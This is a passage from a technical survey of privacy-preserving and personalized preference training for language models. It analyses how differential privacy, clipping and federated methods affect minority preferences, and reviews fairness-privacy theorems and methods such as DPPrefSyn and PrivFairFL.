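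The q-FedAvg experiments also have a smaller version of APPA's problem. Along with its update, each client sends a number that depends on its loss, and the server uses these numbers to scale the combined update. The published algorithm encrypts the update or adds noise to it but sends the number unprotected, so the server could learn which clients the model serves badly. This leak is avoidable because the server needs only the sum of these numbers.

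### A model for each user

With a personal model for each client, the server no longer has to decide whose preferences should prevail. Three recent designs divide the model between server and client in different ways:

| Method | What the client sends | What stays with the client |
|---|---|---|
| FedVPA-GP | An update to a shared selector, and a summary of its preferences | Its records |
| FedGD | An update to a reward model, and which of several trial models fits it best | Its records and its personal reward model |
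| pFedDPO | An update to the whole base model | Its records and a small personal adapter |

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* introduces FedVPA-GP, which represents each client's preferences as a list of 32 numbers. A shared selector uses this list to predict which of two answers the client prefers. The server then trains a policy that also takes the list as input, so one model can answer different users differently.

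A client with few records can't reliably estimate the 32 numbers in its list. Ordinary training pulls uncertain estimates towards a common default, which can leave the list with no information about the client. FedVPA-GP instead pulls these estimates towards the lists of other clients, and each client learns which of the others to rely on. This requires clients to send the mean and variance of their lists to the server, which passes them on to other clients. The message is only 256 bytes, but it directly summarizes someone's preferences, and many more parties receive it than in APPA.

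In tests on HH-RLHF, half the clients had only records about helpfulness and the other half only records about harmlessness. GPT-4o compared the trained Gemma model's answers with those of an untrained baseline. With ten clients, FedVPA-GP won 73% of comparisons on helpfulness and 96% on harmlessness, while FedBiscuit won 52% and 82%. With 100 clients, each holding less data, FedVPA-GP's win rates fell to 60% and 92%.

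New clients also benefited. The system inferred their lists from their own records without further training, and its answers won 63% of comparisons on helpfulness and 91% on harmlessness, two or three points below the results for clients that had taken part. A simpler version, which pulled every list towards the same default, lost seven to nine points.

With a smaller Qwen model, the method served a minority of clients almost as well as a majority. The win rate on helpfulness was 65% when two of the ten clients had helpfulness records and 68% when eight did. But helpfulness and harmlessness records mostly concern different kinds of prompt, so the test doesn't show how well the method serves people who give opposite answers to the same question.

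FedGD, from *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, addresses that harder case by training one shared reward model, which each client then adapts to its own preferences. In a simulation, 40 clients formed four equal groups that disagreed about humour and level of difficulty. The shared model was right only 50% of the time because opposite preferences cancelled out. After ten steps of local training, its accuracy rose to 93%, slightly higher than that of models trained separately for each group.

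Cancellation is useful here because all clients agree on what distinguishes a funny answer from a serious one and disagree only about which is better. Averaging keeps what they agree on and removes the preference, so any client can quickly adapt the resulting model to favor either kind of answer.

This effect largely disappears when group sizes are unequal. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, standard federated averaging produced a model that strongly favoured the majority's taste. On records it got wrong, the model preferred the wrong answer by an average margin of 27, compared with 2.3 when groups were equal. Ten local steps corrected only 2% of these mistakes, and overall accuracy stayed at 62%.

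FedGD therefore estimates which clients belong together and samples the groups equally. This raised accuracy after ten local steps to 92%. The advantage shrinks with more training. With the number of federated rounds doubled to 400, ordinary averaging reached 91% after ten local steps and matched FedGD after 80. Balanced sampling thus mainly saves local computing, which still matters on a phone. It also weakens privacy for minorities, because clients in the small groups take part more than twice as often as the others and so expose more updates to the server.

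The gains were smaller with 34 real annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 55% when annotators trained alone, 63% with ordinary averaging and 64% with FedGD. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 68%, 71% and 72%. Training together clearly helped, but the advantage of balanced sampling is small enough to be due to chance. The annotators averaged about 4,250 records each, so the test provides little evidence about users with only a few.

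pFedDPO keeps the most personal part of the model on the client. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, give each client a private LoRA adapter on top of a shared base model. The client trains both with DPO but sends only the change in the base model. Jiang and Sarkar argue that adapters trained on preferences could reveal sensitive information about a user's behaviour, so clients should not upload them.

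The base model's update still carries such information, because it comes from the same records. The adapters start at zero, so in the first step this update is the same as in ordinary FedDPO, and a server that has both answers could infer a label from the update's direction. Each update also covers all 82 million parameters of the test model, which takes about 330 megabytes. Sending only a LoRA adapter would have required much less data.

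In theory, the adapters absorb some of the disagreement between clients, so the base model receives fewer conflicting updates. Jiang and Sarkar prove a convergence bound in which the remaining disagreement, κ_eff², replaces κ². The bound also has an extra term for adapters that haven't finished training. But κ_eff² is guaranteed to be smaller than κ² only under further conditions, such as clients' adapters changing the model in similar directions. An adapter on the attention layers also can't absorb disagreement that affects other parts of the model.

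In a test with five clients that had 120 records each, pFedDPO's accuracy ranged from about 75% for the worst-served client to 85% for the best. These figures are for the clients' own training records, so they don't show how well the models would predict new choices. Ordinary FedDPO had similar accuracy, so there is little evidence that the adapters made the model more personal.

A user with 13 records, the average in the Chatbot Arena data, probably has too few to train a good adapter alone. FedVPA-GP's approach suits such users better, because inferring a list of 32 numbers with a selector that others have trained takes less data than training a model. A new user could compute the list privately on their own device. But if the policy runs on the developer's server, the list has to go there too, and the developer holds a preference profile of everyone who wants personalized answers.

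## Why privacy noise costs minority preferences more

Differential privacy makes it harder for a model to learn what a minority wants, for two reasons. DP-SGD shortens the largest gradients, which tend to come from people whose choices the model predicts badly. It also adds noise, and a small group has fewer records to average it out. Researchers have measured these effects mainly in classifiers, models that sort images, texts or people into categories. The example of 100 users shows how each effect would work for preferences.

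### What clipping does to 10 dissenters

Without privacy, the reward model settles where 90 gradients of 0.1 towards answer A balance 10 gradients of 0.9 towards answer B. Suppose DP-SGD now caps every gradient at 0.5. The 90 short gradients stay as they are, but each of the 10 long ones shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5. The majority's pull is now stronger, so the margin rises until the two sides balance again. If p is the model's probability that a user prefers A, this happens when

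90 × (1 − p) = 10 × 0.5

The solution is p = 94.4%. The reward margin rises from 2.2 to 2.8, and the odds in favour of A rise from 9:1 to 17:1. Training a policy magnifies the difference. At β = 0.5, the policy favours A by 289:1 instead of 81:1.

For any cap C below 0.9, the odds are 9/C − 1, so a cap of 0.1 gives odds of 89 to 1. As the cap approaches zero, the odds grow without limit. Nearly every record then has the same influence on training, however badly the model predicts it, so the larger group determines the result, as in a majority vote. More data does not help, because 9,000 users against 1,000 give the same odds as 90 against 10.

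The bias disappears if the cap is higher than every gradient. A developer can guarantee this with Cho and Sun's reward head but not with DPO.

Uncorrected randomised response errs in the opposite direction, lowering the margin to 0.8 at ε = 1. At β = 1, the policy would give answer B 31.5% of the time instead of 10%. This helps the dissenters, but it would also make the policy give any unpopular answer more often, including one that people chose only by mistake.

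### What noise does to a small group

Some methods need a separate estimate for each group, such as its average reward. Suppose one group has 100 members and another has 900, and in each of them 90% prefer the same answer. At ε = 1, the typical errors in the estimated share, in percentage points, are:

| Source of error | 100 people | 900 people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in who takes part | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3 |
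| Noise from a trusted trainer (central) | 1.4 | 0.16 | 9 |
| Noise from people flipping their own labels (local) | 9.6 | 3.2 | 3 |

A trusted trainer adds noise of about 1.4 votes to each group's total, whatever the group's size, so the error in the average is nine times larger for a group of 100 than for a group of 900. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, also derives central noise that is inversely proportional to ε times the group's size. In the local setting, each person's noise is independent, so much of it cancels out and the error shrinks with the square root of the group's size. The smaller group's error is then only three times larger, the same ratio as for ordinary sampling error.

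Small groups are better off with central noise, although the ratios alone would suggest the opposite. For the group of 100, local noise adds an error of 9.6 points and central noise adds 1.4. At ε = 1, central noise exceeds ordinary sampling error only in groups of fewer than about 22 people. At ε = 0.1, that threshold rises to about 2,200, and the noise for the religious community of 40 would typically be 35 percentage points.

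An error of a few points matters most when a group is closely divided. Suppose 55% of each group prefer B, and the developer gives each group the answer that appears to have more support. With central noise at ε = 0.1, the developer picks the wrong answer about 30% of the time for the group of 100 and about 0.6% of the time for the group of 900, because the small group's majority is only 5 votes above half, while the large group's is 45.

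Noise in a single shared margin is different. It is equally likely to push the margin towards A or towards B, so on average it favours neither side. A minority is at a particular disadvantage when the model has to learn something that only the minority's records can teach it, such as the group's own reward or the right answer to a question that few other people ask. (Cho and Sun's lower bound on the cost of privacy also depends on a case in which informative records are rare.)

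Noise that averages zero can still produce a consistent bias when it passes through a nonlinear formula. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck, 2021) studied this effect in school funding based on census counts. When noise was added to the counts for privacy, small school districts in New York State typically received too much money and large ones too little, with some losing up to $42,000. Noise therefore doesn't always harm the smaller group. The egalitarian rule could have a similar effect in preference training. Among many groups with about the same reward, those with the noisiest estimates would most often appear worst off, and training would favour them.

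### How the two effects combine

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, express both effects in one formula. Suppose a group has b records in a training batch. The expected error in the private estimate of the group's average gradient is at most

C/(bε) + the average length that clipping removes from the group's gradients

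where C is the cap and ε is the privacy budget for that single step. With a cap of 0.5 and a budget of 1, and the model at its original balance of 90%, the bound is 0.006 for the 90 users who prefer A and 0.45 for the 10 who prefer B. Clipping accounts for 0.40 of the minority's error and noise for only 0.05. Raising the cap to 0.9 would reduce the minority's bound to 0.09, while the majority's would rise only to 0.01.

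A developer who wants the lowest overall error may still choose a low cap. Raising the cap by a small amount lengthens every clipped gradient by that amount, but it also increases the noise by 1/ε times that amount. With 10 clipped gradients, raising the cap reduces overall error only if 1/ε is less than 10, which means the step's budget ε must be above 0.1. For budgets between 0.01 and 0.1, the best cap for the batch as a whole is 0.1, which leaves the majority's gradients intact but cuts the minority's to a ninth of their length. Such budgets are realistic because a long training run has to divide its total budget among many steps.

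### Unequal losses in classifiers

The best-known evidence is in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits but gave it only 500 examples of the digit 8, compared with about 6,000 of each other digit. Without differential privacy, accuracy was 97% on 8s and 99% on 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.2, it fell to 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

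With either clipping or noise alone, accuracy on 8s fell only to 93%, so most of the damage came from the combination. The model could still learn from clipped gradients through many short steps in a consistent direction, and without clipping, the gradients for 8s were long enough to stand out from the noise. When both were used, clipping cut those gradients from lengths of 110 to 170 down to 1, about the size of the noise. Longer training didn't close the gap.

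The same study found larger losses for darker-skinned faces in gender classification and for African-American English in judging whether tweets were positive. The tweet test was artificially easy because the researchers had marked 90% of the tweets with an emoji that identified the right answer. In both tests, the disadvantaged group was also a tiny part of the training data: 500 of 30,000 faces and 1,000 of 61,000 tweets.

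Their experiment with federated learning is closer to language-model training. A model learned to predict the next word in the posts of 80,000 Reddit users, with clipping and noise applied to each user's update. The private and non-private models had similar overall accuracy, about 18%, but the private one used a smaller vocabulary. It did worse for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words and much better for those with extremely small vocabularies, so accuracy shifted towards people whose writing was easy to predict even though the average stayed similar.

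Xu and colleagues repeated the digit experiment and found an even larger loss, with accuracy on 8s falling from 93% to 25%. The size of the effect clearly depends on the training settings. But in two census datasets, where the task was to predict income, being in a smaller group did not mean losing more:

| Dataset | Group | Records | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with DP-SGD | Loss in points |
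|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (ε = 3.1) | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% | 7.4 |
| Adult (ε = 3.1) | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% | 2.8 |
| Dutch (ε = 2.7) | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% | 15.3 |
| Dutch (ε = 2.7) | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 4.7 |

Women were a minority in the Adult data but lost less than men. In the Dutch data, the groups were almost equal in size, and men lost more even though the non-private model had worked better for them. In every case, the group that lost more had longer gradients during private training. A small group often has long gradients because the model has had little chance to learn from it, but a large group can have them too if its data are harder to fit.

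The problem is worse for preferences in one respect, because when two groups disagree about the same pair of answers and nothing in the record identifies the group, the model always predicts the smaller group's choices less well. That alone makes the smaller group's gradients longer. The 10 dissenters therefore can't be both few and easy to predict, as women in the Adult data could be. A minority that mostly asks about different subjects might still be easy to fit, because its preferences needn't conflict with anyone else's.

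### Training for the worst-served group

The effect also depends on what the model is trained to do. Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, compared ordinary training, which minimises average error, with group-robust training, which minimises the error of the worst-served group. The second method is the classifier's counterpart to MaxMin-RLHF. The table gives the gap between the best- and worst-served groups on three of the five datasets:

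| Task | Ordinary, no privacy | Ordinary, ε ≈ 1 | Group-robust, no privacy | Group-robust, ε ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs (accuracy) | 0.556 | 0.770 | 0.514 | 0.056 |
| Topic of a blog post (F1 score) | 0.108 | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.077 |
| Share-price volatility (squared error) | 0.302 | 0.573 | 0.221 | 0.421 |

Privacy widened the gap under ordinary training in all three cases, but privacy almost eliminated the gap for photographs under group-robust training. Hansen and colleagues explain that group-robust training tends to work only when something prevents overfitting, which privacy noise can do.

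They overstate the case in reporting that privacy made group-robust training fairer on four of the five datasets. The gap for blog posts hardly changed. On American product reviews, one of the four, the model's overall F1 score dropped from 0.90 to 0.34, so the smaller gap there benefits no one. Even for photographs, overall accuracy fell from 95% to 87%. The photograph results show that privacy need not widen a gap, but the pattern is too inconsistent to rely on.

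None of these experiments trained a model on preferences. Zhang and colleagues, Wu, Thareja and colleagues, and Cho and Sun all varied ε in preference training, but they reported results for all users together. Their averages can't show whether people with minority preferences lost more. A direct test would train models on data from groups with known, conflicting preferences at several privacy budgets and measure how well each model served each group.

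### An impossibility theorem and its limits

A better algorithm might avoid these losses, unless privacy and fairness conflict in principle. Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* proves that in one sense they do. The theorem covers pure differential privacy, in which δ is zero, and classifiers that answer yes or no, for example to loan applications. For any finite ε, if a private training method guarantees that every classifier it produces is even approximately fair to two groups, it can produce only constant classifiers, which give everyone the same answer.

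The proof has three steps:

1. Under pure differential privacy, changing one person's data can't turn a positive probability into zero, because the probability can shrink only by a factor of up to e^ε. Any dataset can be changed into any other, one person at a time, so a classifier that is possible for one dataset is possible for all of them.
2. The method guarantees fairness for whatever dataset it receives. Every classifier that it might produce must therefore be fair for every possible population.
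3. Take any classifier that isn't constant. It rejects someone in one group and accepts someone in the other. Now imagine a population in which nearly everyone resembles one of these two people, the rejected ones would almost all have repaid their loans, and the accepted ones would almost all have defaulted. The classifier is grossly unfair to this population, so the method can't be allowed to produce it.

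The same reasoning applies to preferences. Suppose a developer guarantees that two groups will always be about equally satisfied. If one group wants A and the other wants B, the policy must give each answer about half the time. Under pure differential privacy, every policy that training might produce must be fair to this divided population. The developer would therefore need to release a roughly 50–50 policy even when all 100 users prefer A.

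Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues had published a similar result for exact fairness in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (2019). Agarwal found an error in the proof, which constructed a case meant to be unfair that was actually fair, and replaced the proof with the argument above.

This argument works only if both guarantees are absolute. If the method has to be fair only with high probability, it may produce an unfair classifier once in a billion runs, and step 2 fails. Cummings and colleagues also proved that a private method can learn accurate classifiers that are approximately fair with high probability. Agarwal's version of the theorem still applies to approximate fairness if the guarantee covers every result.

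Even a tiny positive δ breaks step 1, because a result with probability δ or less on one dataset may have probability zero on the next. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the definition allows a result that is certain on one dataset to be impossible on another that differs in only about two dozen records. Training datasets contain thousands of records, so the chain in step 1 does not hold. This counts against a claim, repeated in *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of fairness, privacy and interpretability, that the impossibility still applies because δ is usually tiny.

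DP-SGD uses a positive δ, so the theorem doesn't apply to most private preference training. Randomised response has a δ of zero, but developers who use it rarely promise that every possible result will be fair. The theorem also requires fairness for every conceivable population, and Agarwal suggests that requiring it only for a more realistic set of populations might allow better results.

### Rare groups and large datasets

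With a positive δ, the conflict is less absolute but can still be severe. In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) study populations with a few common types of people and many rare ones. They consider private methods, with ε up to 1.11 and δ up to 0.01, that make no mistakes on any type that appears more than once in the data. They prove that for some populations, such a method has an overall error below 2.5%, while its error on the rare types is at least 50 percentage points higher.

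Privacy noise harms minority preferences more because differential privacy limits how much a few people's records can together change the probability of any output. For five records at ε = 0.1, that limit is a factor of about 1.6. Sanyal and colleagues prove that a method under this limit will mislabel a type with so few records more than one time in six, if δ is small enough and the two possible labels are equally likely.

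Their illustrative algorithm, which uses randomised response and then takes a majority vote within each type, does much worse than that minimum. At ε = 0.1, only 52.5% of the reported labels are true. A type with five records therefore gets the wrong label about 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a type with 1,000 records, so a model can learn the majority's preferences while learning almost nothing about those of a small minority.

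In experiments with images and law-school records, Sanyal and colleagues usually found that stricter privacy widened the accuracy gap between rare groups and the population as a whole. Under the strictest privacy, the gap sometimes narrowed again because the model had become inaccurate for everyone, so a small gap is evidence of fairness only if the model is also accurate. When they divided the same celebrity photographs by two different sets of attributes, both divisions produced groups of similar sizes, but the small groups lost much more accuracy in one division than in the other, which shows that size alone did not determine which groups suffered.

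*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2023) gives a more encouraging result, a bound on how much a model's fairness can differ from that of the same model trained without privacy. For a model with d parameters and n records, the bound is proportional to √d/(nε), so doubling the data halves it. The bound is also smaller when the model is confident, because a small change in the parameters doesn't alter a confident prediction.

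At ε = 1, they calculated that privacy could change the gap between a group's accuracy and the whole population's by at most 9.8 percentage points with 182,000 photographs and 0.26 points with 1.5 million census records. These models had only a few dozen parameters. Cho and Sun's reward head had 2,049 parameters and was trained on 32,000 records, which would make √d/n about 40 times as large as for the photographs. If everything else in the formula were the same, the bound would exceed 100 points and so guarantee nothing. The theorem also requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, so it does not apply to training a whole language model.

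The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about new data. Mangold and colleagues consider a fixed set of groups that each gain records as the dataset grows. Sanyal and colleagues let the number of rare types grow with the dataset, so each type still has only a few records. A chatbot's users probably include both kinds of minority. Supporters of a national political party would contribute more records as the user base grew, but new users might also bring combinations of preferences that almost nobody else had.

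Mangold and colleagues' bound also doesn't account for clipping, because it assumes that gradients have a known maximum length. More data would reduce the effect of noise on the 10% who prefer B, but if DP-SGD caps their gradients at 0.5, the model will still settle at 94.4%. The bound also measures only the change that privacy causes, so it doesn't count unfairness that the private and non-private policies share, such as when both give everyone answer A.

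### Who is easier to expose

The minority can also get less privacy than the majority from the same training run. If 90 of 100 users prefer A and 10 prefer B, removing one of the 90 lowers A's share from 90% to 89.9%, while removing one of the 10 raises it to 90.9%. A minority user's record moves the result about nine times as far, which makes it easier to detect. The large gradients that DP-SGD clips would also expose these users if left unclipped.

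Differential privacy limits this exposure but doesn't make it equal across users. With the cap at 0.5 and the model at its new balance, each dissenting record contributes a gradient of 0.5, while each majority record contributes 0.056. The noise must be large enough to hide the larger contribution, so it hides the smaller one much better than the guarantee requires. At ε = 1, an attacker who is 50% confident in a guess about the most exposed user might become 73% confident, the most the guarantee allows, while confidence in the same guess about other users might barely change.

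Ferry and colleagues describe experiments in which membership inference attacks succeeded more often against smaller groups and groups whose data were hard to fit. They also cite a theoretical analysis in which groups differ in vulnerability exactly when the model overfits to them to different degrees. Differential privacy limits everyone's vulnerability, and therefore the difference between groups, but the privacy budget often has to be so small that accuracy falls.

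Fairness constraints can increase the exposure. In one set of experiments that Ferry and colleagues review, requiring a classifier to perform equally well across groups made attacks more successful, especially against disadvantaged groups. The classifier had to fit those groups' few records more closely, and in the worst case it memorised them. Attack success rose most where the original model had been most unfair. In other experiments in the survey, fairness constraints sometimes reduced the differences in exposure between groups and sometimes increased them or created new ones.

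Averaging over groups instead of people illustrates the conflict. Each group then has half the total weight, so each of the 10 dissenters has five times the weight of a user in a plain average, and each of the other 90 has about 0.56 times that weight. If the developer keeps the noise that gave everyone ε = 1, ε rises to 5 for the dissenters and falls to about 0.56 for the majority. One dissenter could then make a result up to 148 times as likely, instead of 2.7 times. Restoring ε = 1 for the dissenters would require five times as much noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make the same point about DP-SGD, whose guarantee no longer holds if a developer gives some records extra weight without accounting for it.

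Federated training can expose people with unusual data in another way. Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki study source inference attacks in *FinP*. In these attacks, a server tries to identify which client supplied a known record by testing the record on every client's uploaded model and picking the client whose model fits it best. The attack works particularly well on clients whose data are unlike anyone else's. Zhao and colleagues give the example of people with physical disabilities, whose wearable devices record distinctive movement patterns. They argue that adding the same noise to every client's update can reduce accuracy for everyone without adequately hiding the most distinctive clients.

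Part of their solution is to give less weight to the clients most at risk. They report that, in tests with handwriting, movement and photographs, the full method reduced differences in exposure by up to 57% and changed accuracy by no more than 1.75%. In those tasks, a model can often recognise an unusual client's data without learning much from that client. With preferences, the clients at greatest risk might be the 10 who want answer B, and reducing their weight would protect them by making the model even less likely to give that answer. APPA, which Srewa and Elmalaki also helped to design, does the opposite and gives more weight to badly served groups.

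## Methods that seek privacy and fairness together

Researchers have proposed several ways to make privacy protection less harmful to small groups. Some let groups share what they have in common, some measure how well a model works for each group, and others change how much each record or person can influence training. Only DPPrefSyn, a 2026 method, has been tested on preference training. The evidence for the rest comes from census tables, regression on simulated data, classifiers and estimating averages.

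### Synthetic comparisons from private clusters

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* introduces DPPrefSyn, which turns private records into new comparisons on public prompts:

1. A public embedding model converts each prompt and answer into 1,024 numbers. Subtracting the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's gives a vector that points towards what the person liked.
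2. A private form of principal component analysis finds the 20 directions that capture most of the variation between these vectors.
3. Private clustering sorts the shortened vectors into five clusters.
4. DP-SGD trains a reward head with 20 weights on each cluster.
5. For each public prompt, a language model writes five answers. The developer picks a cluster at random, in proportion to its size, and that cluster's reward head selects the best and worst answers. They form a new preference record unless their scores are too close.

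People who make opposite choices about the same pair produce opposite vectors, so the clustering can separate them without any demographic data.

The guarantee is record-level, so at ε = 4, someone with 13 records would have a total ε of 52 by the standard conversion. The analysis in step 2 and the clustering each use 0.5 of the 4, which leaves 3 for the reward heads. Each head can use the full 3 because each record belongs to only one cluster. The proof also seems to overlook how the developers discard small clusters. They compare exact sizes with the cut-off, so a single record can decide whether a cluster is kept. Adding noise to the sizes would fix this with little downside.

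To test the method, the developers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the preferred answers and then trained it with DPO. GPT-4o compared the model's answers with the preferred answers in the test data. These are the win rates:

| ε | HH-RLHF, private training on real records | HH-RLHF, DPPrefSyn | Summaries, private training on real records | Summaries, DPPrefSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
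| 0.5 | 35.0% | 55.1% | 59.7% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 36.3% | 56.0% | 62.2% | 68.1% |
| 2 | 37.0% | 56.5% | 62.0% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 56.5% | 63.0% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 36.9% | 56.9% | 63.1% | 71.0% |
| No privacy | 38.7% | 57.5% | 64.5% | 72.2% |

DPPrefSyn at ε = 0.5 did better than training on the real records with no privacy. Better answers, rather than better privacy protection, can explain this, because a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model wrote the synthetic ones. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations, private training on real records won 6.1% of comparisons at ε = 4. Using answers from the same Llama model raised this to 9.5%, and DPPrefSyn reached 11.9%. The quality of the answers therefore accounts for about 60% of DPPrefSyn's gain. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers, DPPrefSyn did worse than private training on real records for two of three newer models.

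A small minority can vanish from the synthetic data. With n records and K clusters, the developers discard any cluster with fewer than n/(K + 4) records. For five clusters, the cut-off is 11% of the data. If the 100 users contributed one record each and the 10 who prefer answer B formed their own cluster, that cluster would fall just below the cut-off. The developers set this cut-off because each record in a small cluster takes part in a larger share of the training steps, so the smallest cluster determines how much noise all the reward heads need.

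A minority of 15% would survive and supply about 15% of the synthetic comparisons, but DPO would then merge everyone's preferences into one policy. At β = 0.1, the value used in these experiments, an 85–15 split over two answers becomes odds of about 34 million to 1 in favor of the majority's answer. The developers also tried PPO with the plain average of the five reward heads as the reward. This average gives every cluster equal weight whatever its size, so it would suit a surviving minority much better. PPO's win rate on OpenAssistant was 10.1%, somewhat below DPO's.

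None of these win rates is broken down by group. The developers did test whether the clusters match differences in taste, using GPT-4 to simulate people who wanted answers fit for a primary-school pupil and people who wanted answers fit for a PhD student. The first group supplied 93% of the preferences in one cluster, and the second group supplied 96% of those in the other, but this test used no privacy noise.

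### When separate models hurt the minority

Using several clusters raised DPPrefSyn's win rate at ε = 4, but its developers tested this choice only at that privacy budget, so it might not help under stricter privacy. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) examines the same choice for tables of personal data. Its group-wise method uses 1% of the budget for noisy counts of each group's size and the rest to train a separate data generator for each group. The method has the same record-level guarantee as a single generator because each person belongs to only one group.

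They used about 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, which included roughly ten times as many white people as Black people. They then trained classifiers on the synthetic records to predict income. The table gives results for AIM, the most accurate generator tested, and shows how much AUROC fell, in hundredths, compared with training on the real records.

| Group | One generator, ε = 1 | Separate generators, ε = 1 | One generator, ε = 10 | Separate generators, ε = 10 |
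|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.20 | 1.36 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| White women | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Black men | 2.04 | 2.55 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Black women | 1.91 | 2.71 | 1.27 | 0.75 |

At ε = 10, separate generators helped every group, and Black women most. At ε = 1, they made things worse, especially for Black women and Black men. Each generator has to learn even the patterns that all groups share from only its own group's records, despite its own noise. The small groups weren't tiny, since by the proportions above the training data included around 18,000 Black women, more than the 14,167 private records in DPPrefSyn's OpenAssistant tests.

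The harm also depends on how it is measured. At ε = 1, separate generators produced synthetic records for Black women that matched the real relationships between pairs of attributes slightly better, but classifiers trained on those records were worse. DPPrefSyn may have less of this problem because it learns its 20 directions from everyone's records and leaves each cluster only 20 weights to fit. Measuring each cluster's win rate at ε = 1 would show whether it does.

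### Shared directions and personal weights

SharedRep-RLHF avoids relearning common patterns by describing every group in terms of the same few traits. Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, apply a similar idea to individual users and add user-level privacy. Each user's model is a list of d weights, written as

wᵢ = U · vᵢ

where U is a d × k matrix that everyone shares and vᵢ contains k personal numbers, with k much smaller than d. Training goes as follows:

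1. The server sends the current U to all users.
2. Each user finds the best vᵢ for that U on one batch of their records, then computes a gradient for U on another batch.
3. The server clips each user's gradient, averages the gradients, adds Gaussian noise and updates U.
4. After the last round, each user fits a final vᵢ on records held back for this purpose and never shares it.

The noise in the published U protects everything a user contributed, and the personal part needs no noise because it stays with the user. But the server receives each gradient before adding the noise, so users have to trust the server unless the method is combined with secure aggregation.

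With n users who have m records each, the average squared error exceeds the best possible by an amount of order

d²k/(n²ε²) + d/(nm) + k/m

if the other quantities in the bound stay fixed. The first term is the cost of privacy, the second comes from learning the shared directions, and the third from fitting the personal weights. Only the first depends on ε, and doubling the number of users divides it by four. Snedeker and colleagues improve on the privacy term of an earlier method by a factor of about dk.

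The method needs many users. With d = 2,048 (about the size of Cho and Sun's reward head), k = 2 and ε = 1, the privacy term for the 747 people in the Chatbot Arena dataset is about 15, which is too large to guarantee anything. For a million users, it is less than 0.00001. Training also needs a reasonable initial estimate of U, and the bound for the private method of finding one becomes useful only well above 93,000 users. The personal term is 0.15 for someone with 13 records, regardless of how many other people take part.

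The 10 users who prefer answer B could do well here. If they judge the answers by the same feature as the other 90 but have the opposite preference, the two groups share a direction in U and differ only in the sign of a personal weight. Their gradients for U then don't cancel, unlike their gradients in FedDPO.

The method is more likely to fail people who care about something that hardly anyone else does. The full bound grows as the least common direction becomes rarer. If 10% of users have a weight of 1 on some direction and everyone else has 0, the first two terms can be 1,000 times as large as they would be if everyone had a weight of 1. If only 1% of users have that weight, the factor can be a million. Since the bound covers only the average error across users, the error for a few people could be much larger.

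Preference data would also break several of the theorem's assumptions:

- Labels must be numbers that depend linearly on the features, plus some noise. A preference label is a single bit, and its probability follows the Bradley-Terry curve.
- The loss must be the squared error. Snedeker and colleagues list logistic loss, which reward models use, as an open problem.
- Every feature must vary equally and independently for every user. The features of text are correlated, and a person who asks only about cooking will never produce records that vary in most of them.
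- Everyone must have the same number of records, but Chatbot Arena users differ widely.

A second algorithm in the same paper comes closer to handling preference data. It covers yes-or-no labels, so it could treat each comparison as a classification of the difference between two answers. It drops the assumption about how features vary, and its error doesn't depend on d. But it has to choose from a collection of matrices that grows exponentially, so it shows what is possible in principle but isn't a practical way to train a model. Snedeker and colleagues ran only the first algorithm, on simulated regression data with 20,000 users, 50 features and 10 records per user. Nobody appears to have tried either algorithm on preference data.

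### Measuring each group privately

A developer can also keep a single shared policy and give more weight to groups it serves badly. That requires figures for each group, which the server should not be able to trace to individuals. Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues (2022), in *PrivFairFL*, compute such figures for classifiers in federated learning:

1. Each client splits its group membership and its counts of positive and negative examples into random pieces, and sends the pieces to two or more servers. No server can read them alone.
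2. The servers add up the counts for each group while the numbers are still split.
3. They jointly generate Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, also in split form, and add it to the totals. Nobody learns the exact totals or the noise.
4. The servers publish weights based on the noisy totals, which give more influence to examples from rare combinations of group and label.

This achieves the accuracy of central noise without a trusted trainer. However, the published guarantee covers only one training example. If a client with 50 examples belonged to the other group, 50 counts would change, so ε = 1 does not hide a person's group.

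Another version leaves training unchanged and chooses a separate decision threshold for each group afterwards. It tries 1,001 thresholds and adds noise with scale 1/ε to the counts at each. Every threshold reuses the same examples, so adding up the privacy loss at each one turns a stated budget of ε = 1 into 1,001.

In tests at ε = 1, Pentyala and colleagues measured the gap between two groups in how often the classifier recognised positive cases. On advertising data, reweighting reduced the gap from 0.070 to 0.018 but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. On film ratings, it widened the gap from 0.026 to 0.042. Separate thresholds reduced both gaps to below 0.01, but that result relies on the faulty noise calculation. With 75 and 109 clients, computing the weights took less than four seconds, while finding thresholds took between 40 minutes and 14 days, depending on the cryptography.

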